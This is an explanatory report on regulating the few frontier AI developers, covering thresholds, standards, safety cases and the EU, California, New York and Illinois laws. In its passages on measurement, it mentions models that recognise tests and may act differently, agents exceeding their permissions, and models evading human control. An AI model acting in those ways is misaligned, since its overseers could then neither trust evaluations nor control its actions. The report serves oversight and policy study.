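# How regulators can oversee the safety of a small number of frontier AI developers

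## Who are the few frontier AI developers, and why does their small number matter?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, or models close to them. These models are general-purpose. After training on a vast amount of text, code and images, the same model can write software, summarise a contract or operate a computer for its user. The best-known American developers are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Some governments now regulate such companies because their models may come to cause very large-scale harm. A regulator of frontier AI has unusually few companies to oversee, perhaps ten, whereas a workplace-safety inspectorate oversees many thousands. Much of what is easy or hard about regulating frontier AI follows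 from this small number.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

"Frontier" has two meanings, which Toner and Fist distinguished after running workshops on the subject in 2023. It can mean the most capable models at a given time, a group that changes as the field advances. Or it can mean every model above some fixed level of danger, which eventually includes models far behind the leaders. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the danger-based meaning. Toner and Fist thought the first meaning more workable, and it is better suited to counting companies. Under that definition, however, the number of frontier developers can stay small indefinitely while dangerous models become common.

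Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) puts the number of frontier AI developers in the United States at five to ten. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) gives the same range for the whole world. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one capability index. As of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, Meta's Muse Spark 155 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 152. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order means little. Counting by commercial weight gives a smaller number. In April 2026, Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* described a business dominated by OpenAI and Anthropic, with Meta and xAI apparently unable to keep up.

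A law needs a coverage threshold, a measurable line above which duties apply, because "near the frontier" is too imprecise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds of threshold, based on properties of the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model, the model's performance on tests, and the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users).

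Lawmakers have mostly used training compute as their measure, meaning the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common threshold is a total of 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion operations. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Training compute is a useful measure because a developer knows it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and because a high threshold automatically exempts small companies.

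As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year, and Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of them or keep raising the threshold. Developers can understate their compute too. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if the rules exclude discarded branches and repeated computations, a developer can leave much of its work uncounted. And compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered only Grok 4. The two came out a month apart in 2025, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher.

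The main alternatives are financial thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Some statutes use a developer's annual revenue, which is easy to verify but misses a well-funded laboratory that has no products for sale.

### The risks, and the parts of oversight

The harms at issue are mass casualties and the breakdown of essential services, whether through misuse or by accident. Anderljung and colleagues give the examples of models that let a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mount catastrophic cyberattacks, or evade human control by deceiving the people in charge of them. In 2023 they wrote that no deployed model yet seemed to have such capabilities. That is now less reassuring for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes an October 2026 test on the Firefox browser.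 Firefox's maintainers publish security fixes before the update reaches users, and a model called GLM-5.3 turned those fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The evidence on deception is more contested. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the size of all these risks unsettled, and think that reducing the uncertainty may be regulation's main task for now.

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for regulation, which correspond to the jobs of specifying, monitoring and enforcing. Specifying means deciding how safe a developer must be or what steps it must take. Monitoring means finding out whether the developer meets those requirements, and enforcing means imposing consequences if it doesn't. A licence can serve all three purposes. It is official permission that a firm needs to carry on an activity, and the authority can attach conditions to it, suspend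 it or refuse to renew it. In an audit, someone independent of the people responsible for a firm's records and practices checks them against stated criteria.

All this work is harder because developers know much more about their models than regulators do, a problem economists call information asymmetry. When a model misbehaves in testing, the regulator learns only what the developer reports. Badly drafted rules can widen the gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if duties applied only to models with proven dangerous capabilities, a developer would have good reason not to look for those capabilities.

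### What changes when there are only a few firms

Ten companies are few enough for a regulator to watch each one closely, with a standing team that learns its people and systems. Oversight is also easier because frontier training needs enormous data centres and scarce chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear exporters control. He also expected each developer to make a frontier training run only once or twice a year, which would suit occasional inspection. But releases now come faster. Epoch AI's table shows five numbered OpenAI releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, in under six months. Although not every release involves a training run from scratch, a regulator that visits once a year will mostly examine models that the company has already replaced.

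Having so few developers makes it harder for regulators to compare their safety. In an industry with many similar firms, a regulator can see which ones lag behind and ask why. With five or so developers, one unusual company shifts the average. Catastrophes are also so rare that a clean record is very little evidence that a developer is safe.

Each firm is also hard to replace. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, published before selling shares to the public, shows how quickly customers can come to depend on a developer. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Rivals have models of similar ability, so the main obstacle to replacing a developer is computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing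 shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company as saying that demand exceeds the computing power it has. If its competitors are equally stretched, a suspended developer's customers would have no alternative for some time. A penalty would also affect other companies. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*.

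Finally, each firm has influence over its regulator. Much of the expertise sits inside the companies, so people who want informed rules end up asking them for advice. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among its many authors. Toner and Fist warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Their own workshops drew technical help from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Toner sat on OpenAI's non-profit board at the time, as she disclosed. These ties don't discredit the work, but they show how few other sources of advice there are. The firms' economic weight adds to their influence. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026) reports a Bank for International Settlements estimate that large AI firms, including chip and cloud companies as well as model developers, made about 21 per cent of all US capital investment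 by the end of 2024. Restraint can also favour the largest companies. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fears that a slowdown among them would consolidate their power just as others try to catch up.

### The case for regulating the company

If the firms are few and easy to identify, a law can impose duties on them directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this entity-based regulation and contrast it with rules that apply to particular models or particular uses.

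They cite OpenAI's o1 as evidence against model-based rules. It was released in September 2024, the same month in which California's governor vetoed a bill that used the 10^26 threshold. The advance came from teaching a model to reason at length before answering, so that its ability rose with the computing power spent on each question, rather than from the much bigger training run many had expected. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Amending the definition raises awkward questions, such as whether the computing used to generate artificial training data counts and whether a failed run counts twice when the developer restarts it.

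Use-based rules fail for a different reason. If a model has learnt in training to deceive people, the business that deploys it can't detect or fix the fault. Such rules also spread the burden very widely. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a 2025 Texas bill could have required a small firm to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

The most persuasive argument for regulating companies' conduct is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer may guard a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign state steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It may also create a danger by combining a model that plans well but lacks knowledge of pathogens with a weaker model that has that knowledge. Only a rule about the company's conduct covers these cases. American law already regulates banks this way, because a lapse in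 a bank's processes can suddenly make a sound product risky, but it regulates medicines individually, because a pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

A model-based law also requires somebody to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. An entity-based law avoids this by having the developer report at fixed intervals on any new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems, and separately when it makes a decision that carries serious risk.

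A spending threshold will also need updating. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need changing less often than a compute threshold, which is probably right. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's computing bill for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a $1 billion threshold will not separate the leading developers from the rest for long. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less worried about evasion. A company could split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and regulators would easily notice the split among so few firms.

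A more damaging objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, which a law aimed at the largest developers does not reach. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and admit that they have no very good answer for the systems left outside. They reply that the leading firms will still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, and that governments should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. The reply holds up, but it limits what the approach can achieve. GLM-5.3, the model in the Firefox test, comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company, and anyone can download it. An American law on large developers might have given officials early notice that such a capability was coming, but it could not have stopped the capability from spreading.

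### Will the field stay this small?

Few companies can raise the money to compete at the frontier, and the cost is still rising. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to show that the cost of the most expensive single training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Total spending is far larger. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that it spent nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter alone. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

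Companies that follow the leading developers can spend much less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went on finding out what works, and a competitor that can learn this from the leader may avoid much of that expense. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, six months after Grok 4, matched it on Epoch AI's index with about one eighty-sixth of the training compute, by Epoch's rough figures.

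The best measure of how long a lead lasts is how far behind open-weight models are, since anyone can download and run their parameters. In cyber tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the most capable models have been closed ones every time, with open-weight models months behind. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's figures.

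| Date of finding | What the testers compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| 2026 | Cyber capability (AISI, as reported by The Decoder) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The rows use different tests and show no common trend. If developers tune their open models to do well on public benchmarks, the true lag is longer.

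Forecasts of the market differ. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, calls its structure unsettled and describes four possible outcomes, which depend on whether entry stays expensive and whether customers come to treat models as interchangeable. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that scale made frontier developers few and easy to track, and that they could become more numerous and harder to track if progress comes to depend on something else.

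On current figures, a handful of companies will probably remain alone at the frontier for some years, because being the first to reach a new capability costs billions. However, a regulator that oversees only those companies can expect roughly three to seven months between a capability appearing in a closed model and an equally capable model becoming available for anyone to download.

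## What kinds of safety standard can a regulator set?

Once a regulator knows which five or ten developers it oversees, it must decide what to require of them. It can require a developer to take specific actions, achieve a specific result, manage its own risks, or make a convincing case that its model is safe enough. Regulators of older industries have tried all four. The right choice depends mainly on what the regulator can measure, and the worst harms from frontier AI are very hard to measure.

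### Four kinds of standard

A prescriptive rule specifies the action a firm must take or the technology it must use. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a regulation that could require a chatbot to respond with crisis hotline details when a user asks how to harm themselves. An inspector can check compliance in minutes. Prescriptive rules work when people understand the danger, know a remedy, and can apply the same remedy at every firm.

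A performance standard sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. Under an emissions limit, a factory may fit a filter or change its fuel, as long as its pollution stays below the limit. Similarly, Coglianese and Crum suggest that an AI-assisted braking system should have to pass the same test as any other brakes. Firms can then look for the cheapest method, and the standard still applies when the technology changes. But *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) warns that such rules work poorly when regulators can't define, measure or monitor performance. Performance is harder to define and measure for a general-purpose model than for brakes, because people use the model for many different tasks.

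A management-based rule requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan how to control them and follow the plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the rule that the US Department of Agriculture introduced for meat and poultry plants in 1996. Each plant charts its production process, lists what could contaminate the food at each stage, finds the points where it can control these hazards, and sets a limit for each point. It must also decide in advance what to do when a reading goes over the limit. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but they don't approve the plan beforehand. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a risk-management process for high-risk AI systems, which must run for the whole life of the system and cover foreseeable misuse.

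A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it, and a reviewer looks for flaws in it. For example, an AI developer might argue that its new model can't cause a catastrophe because it lacks the necessary skills, and cite test results as evidence. Safety cases suit industries in which outsiders can't observe the safety outcome itself but can judge the reasons for expecting it.

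Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice between prescriptive, performance and management-based rules depends on how much it costs the government to measure the harm, and on how much firms differ from each other and change over time. Performance standards work best when the harm is cheap to measure, and prescriptive rules when firms are similar and their technology is stable. The case for management-based rules is strong when measurement is expensive and firms vary or keep changing, because the firms know much better than the government how their actions lead to harm.

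Frontier AI mostly fits that last description, though the small number of developers makes differences between firms less of a problem. Those differences are a serious obstacle when a regulator has to write one rule for thousands of food plants, but with ten developers it could write ten sets of requirements. Requirements written for one company would still go out of date as fast as requirements written for all of them. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 how quickly a new training method can make a rule's assumptions wrong.

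### Why a clean record proves little

The most direct performance standard for a frontier developer would be a limit on its probability of causing a catastrophe. For example, a regulator could require each developer to keep its chance of causing a mass-casualty event below 1 in 1,000 per year. But a few years without such an event would not show that the developers comply, because a developer whose risk was above the limit could also go that long without one.

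If one developer's yearly probability of a catastrophe is p, the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a given p at 95% confidence, the regulator needs that chance to be at most 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small. For p = 1/1,000, the regulator would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe.

| Yearly risk to rule out, per developer | Developer-years without a catastrophe | Time needed with five developers | Time needed with ten developers |
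|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 60 years | 30 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600 years | 300 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 6 million years | 3 million years |

Five clean years from five developers would rule out only risks above roughly 11 per cent a year, which nobody would call safe.

Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the risk is the same for every developer and in every year, that one developer's risk of catastrophe is independent of another's, and that people would notice any catastrophe and trace it to the right company. Models change every few months, so a year without a catastrophe in 2024 is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Developers also borrow each other's methods and may share the same flaws, in which case five companies' records provide less evidence than five independent records would. If the risks differ, the calculation limits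 only the average, and a reckless company's risk could be higher than that limit. The calculation also uses only the record of catastrophes. A regulator with other evidence can reasonably be more confident, and most of safety assessment consists of finding that evidence.

Software engineers knew long before language models that testing can't practically show that a system fails extremely rarely. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a control system, such as an aircraft's, that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If the system just met that target, testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because each remaining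 fault is rarer than the last. For one program, the paper projects that testers would need 340,000 years to find the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims about software reliability.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives inputs rarely in real use but testers can supply them quickly, testing takes much less time. At one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, the time needed falls to about 16 months. Language models seem to fit, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Fast testing helps with failures that testers can stage, such as giving a dangerous answer to a question. But three million test prompts without a failure only put the failure rate below about one in a million, so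 a model that handles a billion prompts a year could still fail a thousand times. Somebody also has to judge whether each answer was acceptable, which may take longer than generating it. And testers cannot stage the theft of a model by a foreign state, and its consequences, millions of times.

Officials who write safety rules have reached the same conclusion from experience. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) summarises a workshop with officials from a dozen American agencies, several of whom observed that performance on rare catastrophes has to be predicted because it can't be measured directly. Predictions depend on assumptions, such as how people will react to a fire alarm, and modellers can't simulate every scenario. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm sincerely reads its own data in the most flattering way. The remedy is to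 have a disinterested expert check the analysis, but few experts in frontier AI are independent of the developers.

### What a regulator can measure instead

If catastrophes are too rare to count, the regulator can set a target for something earlier in the chain of events that leads to them. For example, aviation regulators require an aircraft to have enough engine power to reach cruising altitude quickly, which they can check without waiting for crashes. This is a good target only because engine power affects safety, and any substitute measure used for frontier AI must affect safety too.

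Capability thresholds come earliest in the chain. Before release, the developer tests whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to cause that harm however recklessly people use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) bases a sample safety case on this reasoning. The sample case includes a margin for a year of better prompting and supporting software, as well as some further training. The argument stops working once a model crosses the threshold, which is when the danger becomes real, and the developer then needs a different reason for thinking the model safe. Models have probably already crossed the threshold for some kinds of cyberattack, as GLM-5.3's results on Firefox suggest.

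At that point the developer has to rely on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output and monitoring accounts. A regulator could require these safeguards to withstand a minimum amount of effort by hired expert attackers. This is a useful test of how the system holds up against determined attackers, but it covers only the attacks that the testers thought of, and a new technique can invalidate a recent result. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and they called for significant research into new techniques.

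The rate of unauthorised actions has the great advantage that developers can measure it. Many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A developer can record how often an agent exceeds its permissions, for example by opening a network connection that its instructions forbid, and can start during internal use, before any customer has the model. By the arithmetic given earlier, 3,000 representative tasks without a breach put the rate below about 1 in 1,000. It is harder to infer the risk of a catastrophe from this rate. Coglianese and Nash point out that an emissions limit depends on knowing how a dose of pollution affects health. There is no such dose-response curve for small breaches by AI agents, and halving them might not halve the risk of a disaster. A developer that monitors less will also record fewer breaches. So although a rising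 rate is a good reason to intervene, a low rate is only weak evidence of safety.

The remaining substitute is the quality of the developer's process, which management-based rules try to ensure. Coglianese and Crum cite research suggesting that such rules can work. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required firms to plan for pollution prevention, and foodborne illness fell after the food-safety rule. But both harms are common, so researchers could check whether the plans worked and firms could learn from their failures. A developer planning against a catastrophe that has never happened gets no such feedback, and it may fully follow a plan that misses the real danger. Process checks are still worth including because they can catch problems that model tests can't, such as poor vetting of staff or weak protection against theft.

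The effect of a process rule also depends on whether the firm must follow its own plan. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but doesn't require them to carry those reductions out. The stricter federal rule on chemical accidents requires firms to certify their operating procedures every year and audit their compliance every three years. The stricter approach makes more sense for frontier AI, because commercial pressure gives a developer reason to abandon an inconvenient plan.

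### Gaming, and models that recognise a test

Every measurable target gives firms a reason to improve the measurement rather than what it is meant to measure. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) uses Volkswagen as its example of fraud. The company evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them, so the cars polluted more on the road.

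Firms can also meet the letter of a standard at the lowest cost and neglect its purpose. An AI developer could train its model to refuse the kinds of request that appear in a known evaluation but not close variants of them. Sometimes the regulator is at fault for choosing too narrow a target. American rules once required medicine bottles that children couldn't open. Many adults couldn't open them either and left the caps off, which increased the risk of poisoning. A crude limit on harmful answers could have a similar effect if developers met it by making their models refuse legitimate security work, and defenders then moved to less careful suppliers.

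A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, a problem that Volkswagen's regulators never faced. In Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes remarked that the situation looked like a test. Such remarks make the test results weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real use, though they don't show that it would behave worse there. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, 3,000 test runs without a failure limit the failure rate in tests but provide very little evidence of the failure rate in real use. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the remarks gives only a minimum for how often this happens.

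A regulator could make tests unannounced and varied by keeping its questions secret, replacing them often and choosing the date itself. As a precedent, Coglianese and Lazer report that American environmental officials may inspect chemical plants without warning to see whether firms follow their own risk plans. Such tests deal well with a developer that prepares for a known exam, but they do less about a model that notices an artificial scenario, since changing the date doesn't make the scenario more realistic.

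A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, so testers need to make tests realistic and check them against ordinary use. Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The equivalent for AI is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work, while protecting users' privacy. Testers can also build new scenarios from real tasks, or hide a test inside a long real assignment. Researchers can look inside the model for patterns of activity that accompany suspicion of a test, suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. None of these methods is conclusive, and all of them require skilled labour and deep access to the developer's systems. The small number of developers helps, because a regulator can tailor tests to ten companies but could never do so for thousands.

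### When safety cases work better than rules

A safety case can bring all this evidence together. Buhl and colleagues divide it into four parts. The scope describes the system and who can use it. The objectives state how safe it must be, the arguments explain why it meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. Their sample case covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The evidence includes capability tests, a report by outside testers who attacked the system, expert advice on where to set the danger thresholds, and a forecast of how later improvements might affect these findings. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

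Buhl and colleagues offer the sample argument only as an illustration, and its main number is doubtful. A clean record would have to cover about 30 million system-years to support it, and none of the listed evidence can produce a probability that small either, so the number could only be an expert judgement. The argument is still useful because the developer has to write down the assumptions behind that judgement, and a reviewer can challenge them one at a time.

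A compliance assessment checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. In a safety case, the developer must also show that the framework is good enough, for instance by explaining why a model just below a capability threshold is safe to release. Energy and transport companies adopted safety cases after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that design rules didn't lead firms to think about the safety of the whole system. Critics of safety cases say that a long and impressive document can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

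They list six conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules. The first is that good rules are hard to write. They thought this likely for frontier AI because the systems are new, general-purpose and poorly understood, which is still true. Another is that rules are slow to change. OpenAI put out five numbered releases in under six months, so a rule that took a year to amend would lag well behind the models it covered.

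Safety cases also make more sense when developers know much more than the regulator, because they require the better-informed party to do the explaining. Buhl and colleagues expected government AI safety institutes to narrow the gap somewhat, and they saw a duty to submit safety cases as an extension of the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump has since rescinded that order, so such a duty would now need a different basis. High risk also favors safety cases, because it justifies their extra cost. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues judged it only possible that frontier AI met this condition, because experts disagreed. Experts still disagree about loss of human control, but the evidence on cyberattacks is now much stronger.

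The most relevant condition here is that the requirement covers few developers. The costs then fall on a handful of companies, enforcement is cheaper, and officials can review each case promptly and thoroughly. Buhl and colleagues thought that frontier AI met this condition but weren't sure it would last. The number of developers has stayed small so far, but their condition also calls for few systems, and that looks less certain. If ten developers all released models at OpenAI's recent pace, a regulator would receive about a hundred safety cases a year, not counting models kept inside the companies. To review them promptly and thoroughly, the regulator would need developers to amend existing cases and submit a full new one only when the old argument no longer holds.

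Finally, developers must be able to afford the work and tolerate the legal uncertainty. Companies that spend billions of dollars on computing can pay people to write a safety case.

These conditions support using safety cases at the frontier, but specific rules have advantages that matter more when firms are few and powerful. Rules are usually public and short, so outsiders can see whether the regulator enforces them. Safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, and approval depends on an official's judgement, which makes favouritism easier. A regulator that never writes rules may also fail to develop its own expertise. Buhl and colleagues don't think these advantages are decisive, because companies may find it easier to lobby over a new rule than over the review of a particular safety case. They suggest that regulators publish their review criteria, explain individual decisions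 or submit to audits. With so few firms to oversee, a regulator should probably do all three.

### From principles to rules

A regulator can choose a different level of detail for each requirement. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum. At one end is a principle, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure. At the other is a rule that developers must train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to shape a model's answers. The rule is easier to enforce, but it would tie developers to that method even after a better one appeared.

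Schuett and colleagues recommend starting near the principles end. Lawmakers would require developers to follow broad principles, regulators and independent assessors would watch closely how they do it, and the government would urgently build up its own expertise. As good practice became clearer, officials would turn more of the principles into rules. The advice depends on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast.
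- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Most of these assumptions are easy to accept, but the sixth is the crux. It has some support, because criticising a concrete proposal is usually easier than writing one, but spotting what a sophisticated safety plan has left out takes nearly as much knowledge as drafting the plan. The fourth and fifth assumptions are also worrying in combination, because they describe companies with the wrong incentives using their discretion under officials who know less than they do. The scheme therefore needs close oversight. If the regulator lacks the staff and access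 to provide it, a principle amounts to self-regulation, and even a crude rule might protect the public better. Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach may be preferable if their assumptions don't hold.

In 2024, 16 companies had voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, and four had done so. Some legislatures now require these frameworks, which is a management-based rule that leaves most of the content to the developer. The next candidates for firm rules are duties that don't depend on unsettled science, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, access for outside assessors, and basic security against the theft of models. Coglianese and Nash note that prescriptive standards may be better when the stakes are high and existing technology is known to work. Ordinary computer security comes closer to fitting that description than any method of making a model's behaviour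 reliable.

Regulators can also soften a prescriptive rule with an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it demonstrates a comparable result. For frontier AI, a rule might specify a particular test for dangerous capabilities and let a developer substitute its own if it can show that its test is at least as likely to find them. The developer could then use a better test, and the regulator could still enforce the specified one if the developer had no adequate substitute.

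## What do current laws require of frontier developers?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all chosen management-based rules for frontier AI, centred on the developer's own safety framework. They also require developers to report certain accidents to officials. No legislature has set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds the same core duties in all of them. It attributes this partly to the small size of the industry, since largely the same developers gave their views on every text.

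The European and Californian rules are in force as of December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois delays its most demanding duties for another year.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
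| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of models the AI Office designates | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Review of the framework | Yearly, under the Code | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens lives imminently | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it threatens lives imminently | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it threatens lives imminently |
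| Who receives reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Compulsory outside check | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | None | None | Yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

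Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, while California can recover at most $1 million for one violation.

### Which developers the laws cover

The three states define frontier developers in almost the same words. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model and report incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large ones.

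It is hard to say which companies meet this definition, because developers seldom publish how much computing they use in training. As of May 2026, CSIS found only three models that Epoch AI put above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. On those figures, the state laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI. The true number of companies is probably higher, because Epoch AI's figures are estimates and the laws also count training that a developer has only begun. The Paypers, a trade publication, names Anthropic alongside OpenAI as a company that must register in New York. California has told its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

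European Union law covers more models than the American laws do. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with 10^25 operations or more, whatever the developer's revenue. By CSIS's count, this threshold brought in about fifteen more models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, can also designate a smaller model that it considers a systemic risk. It could therefore cover a capable model trained with too little compute to fall under the American laws.

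The laws also cover different harms. In all three states, a catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. European rules add dangers such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

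*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York's governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Some published summaries give a threshold of 100 deaths and a minimum computing cost of $100 million, but both figures come from an earlier version. The amended law follows California's on both points.

### What developers must publish

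In each state, a large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

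Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can put the report's contents in the system card it already publishes with a model, so the extra work may be modest. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if they describe what they removed and why.

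These reports are due only when a company makes a model available to others. A developer could use a dangerous model internally for months beforehand, so the states also require a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. These summaries are due every three months by default, but California lets the developer specify a different "reasonable schedule". New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, requires the new state office to agree to any other schedule. Illinois requires its agency to agree too.

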